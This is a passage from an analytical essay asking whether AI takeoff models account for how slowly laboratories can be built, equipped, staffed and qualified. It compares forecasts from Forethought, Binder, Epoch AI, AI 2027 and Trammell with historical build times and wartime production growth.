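Construction planners have worked with this trade-off since *Critical Path Planning & Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) gave each job in a project its own range of times and costs. The method produces a series of schedules, each with the lowest direct cost for its length. To shorten a project, the planner speeds up whichever job is cheapest to speed up on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent jobs. Eventually another chain becomes just as long, and the planner has to pay to speed up both at once. The cost of each month saved therefore rises, even if the cost per month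 of shortening any single job stays constant.

Builders usually speed up a job with overtime, more workers or extra shifts. All three reduce how much each person gets done in an hour, according to New Horizons Foundation's *Schedule Compression Effects on Labor Productivity*.

Extra workers eventually get in each other's way. In a laboratory, the people installing ducts, pipes and cables in the ceiling may all need the same ladder space on the same day. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor describes a model in which workers lose no efficiency to crowding at 191 square feet each, but lose half at 90. On a floor of 19,100 square feet, 100 workers have 191 square feet each. If the contractor brings in 212, they have about 90 each and do the work of 106, so output rises by 6% while the wage bill more than doubles.

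The model covers jobs of 2,000 to 150,000 working hours, so it fits a modest laboratory better than a chip plant that takes 30 million hours. Other evidence is limited but shows an effect in the same direction. *CPM Schedule Density* found that labour productivity on five construction projects fell as more activities overlapped. *Fundamental Principles for Avoiding Congested Work Areas* (2006) notes that there is little data on how large the loss is.

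Many small laboratories in separate buildings avoid this problem because a crew in one city doesn't block a crew in another, but the laboratories still compete for the same workers.

### Preparing before the decision

Another way to shorten B is to do some of the work before anyone decides to build. The hypothetical laboratory described at the start, with its 16-month wait for ventilation and electrical equipment, took 25 months on the original budget. If the new capacity is ten times the old, preparation has these effects on the schedule and on the 60,000 experiments:

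| Ready before the decision | Months to first valid result | Months to finish the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 28.5 |
| Design | 22 | 25.8 |
| Design and permits | 22 | 25.8 |
| Design and equipment | 18 | 22.2 |
| Design, permits and equipment | 14 | 18.6 |

Getting permits early saves no time if the builders still have to wait for equipment, but it saves four months if the equipment is already in a warehouse. Early permits are cheap, and Epoch AI notes that a company can start on them before it has funding. They also remove some uncertainty, since the time needed for regulatory approval can vary tremendously, according to eCampusOntario's *Advanced Scheduling Techniques*.

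Whether preparation is worth its price depends on how likely the owner is to need the laboratory. Suppose the new facilities cost $100 million, including $20 million for design, permits and equipment, and each month saved on the programme is worth $5 million. Preparation means spending the $20 million early, and the owner loses that money only if it never needs the laboratory. This saves 9.9 months, worth about $50 million, so it pays if the chance of needing the laboratory is above about 29%. Building everything in advance saves another 12.6 months but puts the other $80 million at risk, so the extra spending pays only if that chance is above about 56%.

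Storage, upkeep, interest and the risk that equipment goes out of date would raise both thresholds, and a resale market would lower them. At Oak Ridge, for example, Groves's team started K-25 with a power station that a public utility would have bought. A building with good ventilation and plenty of power suits many kinds of research, but instruments chosen in 2026 may not suit the experiments that AI systems propose in 2029.

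Ordering equipment early can save some of the time that keeping it in a warehouse would save. An owner can pay a deposit for a place in a manufacturer's queue and cancel or sell the place later. But reserving a place doesn't increase the factory's output, so a government that wants a thousand laboratories would have to pay manufacturers to expand years before it needs the equipment.

Trained people are the hardest thing to keep in reserve, because they need work to stay skilled. The Baltimore vaccine plant was still short of trained staff when the pandemic began, after eight years of federal support. Running ordinary research in a reserve laboratory between emergencies would keep its staff in practice, reveal faults early, and pay for part of the upkeep.

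## What models of AI takeoff assume about physical capacity

Whether it is worth holding permits, equipment or whole laboratories in reserve depends partly on how fast industry could supply new ones once AI can do most work. Several researchers have estimated how quickly factories and robots could multiply in that situation, but their estimates rarely include laboratories, so it takes some work to determine how well the figures apply to them.

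### Robots that earn their own price

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar start with a period in which AI systems direct human workers through phones and cameras. They guess that this would double what each worker produces, that better-run firms would triple output, and that office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. They round the combined gain down to about tenfold. Beyond that, robots would have to replace the workers and build more robots, so growth would depend on how long the stock of robots takes to double. The most recent doubling took six years. With today's physical technology and abundant AI to run the machines, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a doubling would take about one year.

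They reach this figure in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion worth of buildings and machines. If all that value had gone into more buildings and machines, the stock would have doubled in about two years. This estimate leaves out the cost of human labour, but Davidson and Hadshar expect day-and-night operation to make up for that. They also expect AI managers to shorten the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

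The other calculation estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running day and night would work three times as many hours, and under expert direction it might do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it would earn that back in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar think a five-month doubling time is too short, for two reasons that also apply to laboratories. First, a robot's price includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the owner spreads the factory's cost over many years. If the owner normally spreads it over ten years, a 12-month doubling time would mean recovering it in one year, which makes the charge ten times larger. Second, building factories faster costs more. A new factory now takes one to two years to build, and a five-month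 doubling time would require building one about 50 times faster, in weeks. They expect "very large cost penalties" for this but do not estimate them. They judge that both problems fade at a doubling time of about two years, but then shorten the estimate again because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's present cost.

The penalty for haste therefore rests on a judgement about when it stops mattering, and the studies of rushed projects described earlier offer little help with a cut of 98%. The note also gives inconsistent results, with about a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The appendix points out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years.

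Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to get cheaper with experience, so that the growth rate of the robot stock doubles after every one to five doublings in their number. If the growth rate doubles after every three, and the first doubling of the stock takes a year, the stock grows a thousandfold in about five and a half years. If the first doubling takes three years, the thousandfold increase takes 16 years. AI research effort growing 25-fold a year would grow a thousandfold in a little over two years.

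### The economy as a list of purchases

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts from much more detailed data, the US government's input-output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other. Binder works at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of American steel needs for 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy described this way could grow if it reinvested everything.

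The idea is easiest to see with a single industry that makes machines. Suppose each dollar of output uses 40 cents of materials and wears out 10 cents of machinery, and the industry needs 80 cents' worth of machines to produce a dollar of output a year. The remaining 50 cents can buy new machines, so

growth rate = (1 − 0.40 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.625 a year,

and the economy doubles in about 13 months. Binder does this for about 400 industries at once and finds the mix of them that grows fastest. It contains far more machinery and metal production than today's economy and far fewer consumer goods and services.

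Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, assumes that robots and computers replace all workers, at a cost of $30,000 for each robot body. The robots and computers have little effect on the growth rate because they are a small part of what the economy has to produce. How intensively factories run matters more. If plants ran at the level that the Census Bureau's survey treats as an emergency, the growth rate would be 0.788 a year, which is a doubling every 11 months.

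This speed assumes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. If the technology arrived today, Binder thinks total output would take several years to double, because "the factories and machines needed to automate production do not yet exist". Electricity generation would double in about four years and again two years later. If people consumed half of the output, the fully automated economy would double every 20 months.

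Binder assumes 2017 methods throughout and considers his rates conservative, since a robot economy would redesign its factories. But all the rates assume full automation, including construction and repair.

### How delays slow the growth

A machine ordered today starts work later, when the economy has already grown. If *r* is the growth rate without delays and *L* is the average wait, in years, between paying for a machine or building and using it, the growth rate *g* solves

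g = r × e^(−g×L).

With Binder's rate of 0.788 and the same wait for everything, the doubling times are:

| Average wait before capital is useful | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 a year | 11 months |
| 3 months | 0.67 | 12 months |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 14 months |
| 12 months | 0.49 | 17 months |
| 24 months | 0.37 | 22 months |
| 36 months | 0.31 | 27 months |

Binder's full calculation assumes a one-month wait for equipment, a six-month wait for structures, and mining that becomes twice as capital-intensive. These assumptions lower the growth rate to 0.59 per year, or a doubling every 14 months. The table supports his view that construction delays would not prevent a boom, since even a three-year wait for everything leaves a doubling time of a little over two years.

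Long waits also weaken the effect of better technology. *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that when the wait is as long as the doubling time, the wait largely sets the growth rate. Doubling the productivity of capital almost doubles the growth rate if the wait is one month, but raises it by only about 44% if the wait is two years.

Binder counts only about half the construction time as waiting, because a builder pays for materials gradually. That is reasonable for construction but not for commissioning and qualification, when the owner has already paid for almost everything. If a plant takes 12 months to build and six to qualify, the money spent on it is idle for an average of about 12 months, rather than the nine given by halving the whole 18. The Kansas animal-disease laboratory took seven years to build and will have waited about five more for its main permit, so by the same reckoning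 its money will have been idle for an average of eight and a half years.

If one kind of building is slow to construct, the growth of the whole economy hardly changes, but fewer of those buildings are open at any time. Suppose an economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year and orders laboratories in proportion to its size, and each laboratory takes three years to open. The economy is almost six times larger when a laboratory opens than when it was ordered, so only about a sixth as many laboratories are open as there would be without the delay.

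### How fast production has grown in wars

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) use past emergencies instead of economic theory. They compare the yearly growth multiplier of output before and after a sudden rise in demand, where a multiplier of 2 means that output doubles each year.

| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Doubling time after |
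|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

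Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock raises the multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range excludes the extremes in their table. The multiplier for rubber rose 4.65-fold because the industry started from almost nothing, and building it still took four years. The multiplier for drones rose only 1.2-fold, though drone makers had no purpose-built factories at first and eventually produced more than two million a year.

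The American figures show how much existing factories help. Car companies switched to making military vehicles with the buildings, presses and assembly workers they already had. No large industry is similar enough to switch to making laboratory instruments, although electronics firms could probably make some of the parts.

Suppose instrument makers now produce a tenth of the existing stock each year, as assumed earlier, and their output began to grow as fast as American fighter production did. The world would have ten times as many instruments after about four and a half years and a thousand times as many after nine. No industry in the table kept up such growth for nine years, even though governments could order other industries to help several of them.

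Denain and Rivière also look at what factories need to make robots. A new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build but can be ready in six to nine, while an equivalent one in most Western countries takes two years or more. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial cars in eight months. Converting a Western car plant takes six to ten months. Precision gears for robot joints are the parts in shortest supply, and current gear output could support about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, compared with the roughly 16,000 built in 2025.

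Denain and Rivière think that if demand for robots jumped at the end of 2027, humanoid production could clearly reach 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. They assume that people run the expansion and mostly set aside the possibility that robots help build robots. Their figures are therefore a good guide to the first few years, before many robots exist, but probably too low for later years.

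### A million robots a month

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the expansion is much faster. In mid-2028 a superintelligent AI manages new economic zones in the United States and China, where governments have waived most rules so that companies can build factories and laboratories. The AI instructs workers through smartphones and glasses. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month, and their economy would double in about a year even if cut off from the rest of the world.

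Kokotajlo and colleagues start from the Second World War, when car factories switched to making tanks and planes, and guess that a million superintelligences could manage such a conversion about five times faster. They also calculate that Tesla's Shanghai factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. Weight is a poor measure of how hard a laboratory is to copy, though, because a few tons of instruments can be harder to make than thousands of tons of steel.

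A million robots a month is 12 million a year, two years before Denain and Rivière would expect 5–10 million humanoids to be plausible. The comparison is loose because many of the scenario's robots would not be humanoid. Most of the gap comes from assuming that AI manages everything better than people could. That may be right, but no factory has yet been run that way, so no data supports the factor of five.

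*AI 2040*, a later scenario from the same AI Futures Project team, describes what they would recommend. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and to limit robot production. World output still grows roughly 200-fold in the 2030s, a doubling every 16 months, according to a footnote that a reader quotes in the comments. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes this growth as roughly a doubling every year. So even this deliberately slow plan depends on industry expanding about as fast as Binder's fully automated economy does with its delays included.

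### When more researchers stop helping

These estimates are about making things. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes a further limit on research. A company that doubles its factories can make twice as many goods, but if it doubles its researchers, both halves might write the same paper, and the second copy would add almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can do different things at once and combine the results.

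Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean tools that let more research be done at once, such as a simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many changes to a production line at the same time, or software that coordinates a team of AI agents. In his model, effective research is the smaller of the research inputs available and the amount that today's tools can use at once. If the tools can coordinate 10,000 AI researchers, a company with a million gets no more done than a company with 10,000 until the tools improve.

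Research inputs could grow very fast once AI can do research. What happens then depends on how quickly the tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as research inputs, progress keeps accelerating as it does in standard models.
- If they improve more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
- If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

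Trammell does not say which is most likely, and he notes that researchers have barely studied the question. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time, and finding the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

The distinction between research inputs and parallelization technology comes from work mainly about AI research, but it is also useful for laboratories. Building more laboratories raises research inputs, while methods that let researchers at one site trust results from another, such as Intel's rule of copying a process exactly, are closer to parallelization technology. A government that can't combine its laboratories' results could get little more from a thousand of them than from a hundred.

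Economists use the term "weak links" for a related idea: when a product needs many different tasks, speeding up most of them leaves the slow ones limiting the overall pace. If experiments take 60% of a project's time and AI makes the rest instantaneous, the project finishes only 1.7 times as fast. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that within individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Automation therefore helps by moving tasks to machines, which improve faster. They argue that the tasks left behind would limit any explosion in growth, though they call their numbers preliminary.

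In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but they still think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They suggest a baseline of 4–5%, which would double the economy in 14 to 18 years. They cite Dario Amodei's suggestion of 10–15%.

Binder uses the same arithmetic to answer the weak-links argument. If people still had to do one task in 20, he writes, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could do the remaining one. He expects AI to have learned that task by then. The disagreement is partly that Moll and Imas forecast GDP and Binder forecasts physical output. It is also about whether freed workers can take over the tasks AI can't do. A warehouse worker can learn to load machines in a few weeks, but learning to find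 out why two drug tests gave different results takes much longer.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

*If Anyone Builds It* gives the strongest argument that AI would need far fewer experiments than people do. Astronomers could not test Einstein's theory of general relativity on new data until an eclipse in 1919, but the wait did not hold up physics. The theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, so careful thinkers could tell it was right. The book also suggests preparing for several answers at once, as engineers did when they programmed GPS satellites with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not.

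The spare tubes in Hanford's first reactor also provided a margin for error, and an AI system that was good at designing in such margins could skip many pilot tests.

Simulation could replace some physical trials. AI systems have learned to control robots by training partly, and sometimes entirely, in simulation. A reliable simulation of a fermenter or a chipmaking process would let engineers run thousands of trials in parallel before building anything.

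The argument is weaker where nobody has yet measured the important facts. Einstein could rely on observations of Mercury's orbit that astronomers had recorded long before he needed them. At Hanford, the spare tubes helped because adding uranium happened to be the right remedy. More thought about existing data may not explain why the worm-ageing trials vary, and a simulation of those worms would have to include the cause, which nobody has found.

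People who expect physical steps to dominate can also use an analogy from If Anyone Builds It. Someone spends three hours buying groceries, two of them travelling on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the total to an hour and 12 minutes, only 2.5 times as fast, because picking the groceries still takes an hour. If Anyone Builds It concedes that even very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results, but expects the wait to be much shorter than most people imagine.

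Amodei takes a position between these views in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He lists the speed of the outside world among the limits on what intelligence can achieve, along with missing data, systems that are hard to predict, human rules and the laws of physics. He thinks these limits are strongest at first and that AI would gradually find ways around many of them. In biology, he expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten, and he doubts it could go much faster because some experiments must be done in sequence.

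Amodei's estimate gives a rough idea of how many laboratories a tenfold speed-up might need. If the whole speed-up came from running more experiments, and the new laboratories took two years to open, the formula for time saved gives about 12 times today's capacity to fit 100 years of work into ten, and 16 times to fit 50 years into five. If the laboratories took four years to open, fitting 50 years into five would need 46 times today's capacity. Amodei expects much of the speed-up to come from better experiments, so the capacity needed could be far lower.

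Fields probably differ more than these general arguments suggest in how many experiments reasoning can replace. It can replace the most where good theory and plenty of data already exist, as in optics or mechanical design. It will replace fewer in cell biology, where laboratories can get different results even with identical cells and drugs.

### Where laboratories appear in the models

None of these models includes a separate variable for the number of experiments that physical laboratories can run. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, is typical. Its three parts link investment to computing power, computing power to automated tasks, and automated tasks to economic output.

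| Work | What grows | How experiments come in |
|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | computing power, automated tasks, output | no part for laboratories |
| Forethought | robots and factories | a remark that a lack of facilities for experiments could delay some technologies |
| Binder | output of about 400 industries | not at all, because he assumes no research |
| Denain and Rivière | robots, limited by factories and parts | not at all |
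| *AI 2027* | AI researchers, computing power, robots | computing power limits AI experiments; new zones contain laboratories |
| Trammell | research inputs and the tools to use them at once | as steps that must follow one another |

*AI 2027* comes closest to modelling a limit on experiments, but only for those run on computers. In September 2027, 300,000 copies of an AI researcher think about 50 times as fast as a person, but together they speed up progress on algorithms only about 50-fold because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. The story has no comparable limit for biology or materials, and by 2028 new medicines arrive every week.

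Factory growth therefore has to serve as a proxy for laboratory growth, and the resulting estimates can be too high or too low. They can be too low because laboratories are a tiny part of the economy, so a country could build ten times as many by moving money and workers from other projects, without any general industrial growth.

Models of AI takeoff can be too optimistic about how quickly new laboratories and plants become useful. A car factory's managers can see within days whether its cars run, but a new laboratory's staff may need a year or more to show that their results agree with those of other laboratories. Regulators also approve vaccine plants and high-containment laboratories site by site. More robots and steel would not shorten these stages much.

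Epoch AI's newsletter proposes filling this gap by choosing a specific technology, stating what the AI systems can do, and estimating how long they would need to develop it. Binder's study of solar power found that a stripped-down system could double within weeks if robots did the work. A similar study of a laboratory would have to include the time needed to get instruments, train staff and compare the laboratory with other sites, as well as the number of rounds of experiments.

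### The assumed build times against the record

The build times in these models mostly come from car factories, which are simpler to prove than most of the facilities described earlier.

| Assumption | Closest cases | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Converted Western factory in 6–10 months (Denain and Rivière) | Marburg vaccine plant, 6 months; Birmingham testing laboratory, 9 weeks | well, if the building and staff are suitable |
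| New Western factory in two years or more (Denain and Rivière) | Iowa fermentation plant, 14–25 months planned; BioNTech's container plants, 3½ years or more | well for construction, too short for regulated plants |
| New Chinese factory in 6–9 months (Denain and Rivière) | none; Taiwan's much larger chip plants take 19–21 months | plausible for simple assembly, optimistic for chips |
| Average waits of one month for equipment and six for structures (*The AI Industrial Explosion*) | large generators, about two years; Ginkgo's larger laboratory, about four | optimistic with today's suppliers |
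| Structures in 3–6 months, built by robots (*The AI Industrial Explosion*) | none | needs builders that do not exist |
| Factory conversion five times faster than in the Second World War (*AI 2027*) | none | needs superintelligent managers |

Conversions fit best, probably because Denain and Rivière's figures come from real conversions, though suitable buildings would run out, as idle vaccine plants would.

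Some of the figures also leave out the time spent on the site, design and permits before groundbreaking. Tesla's eight months in Shanghai run from groundbreaking to trial cars, while the facility cases run, where the records allow, from the decision to build to the first valid result. Rapidus took 22 months from groundbreaking to its first working transistors, but almost three years from its founding. The steps before groundbreaking could take longer than usual if many facilities were being built at once.

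The assumption of a one-month wait for equipment differs most from current conditions. Binder notes that specialised items can take more than a year, and he expects a growing economy to expand its suppliers. That is reasonable once the expansion is under way, but the first orders would join the existing queues for generators and lithography machines.

Robots could greatly shorten construction, but construction time often doesn't determine when a laboratory opens, as the Boston and Kansas laboratories showed. Even if robots could build a high-containment laboratory in three months, its owner would still have to test the seals and register it.

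Robots that can do such building work are not yet on sale. Denain and Rivière report that most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work and that buyers want them mainly for research and marketing. Better ones will need new motors, gears and batteries, which engineers will have to test in laboratories and pilot plants. People would therefore have to build the first wave of extra laboratories, with today's suppliers, permits and training times.
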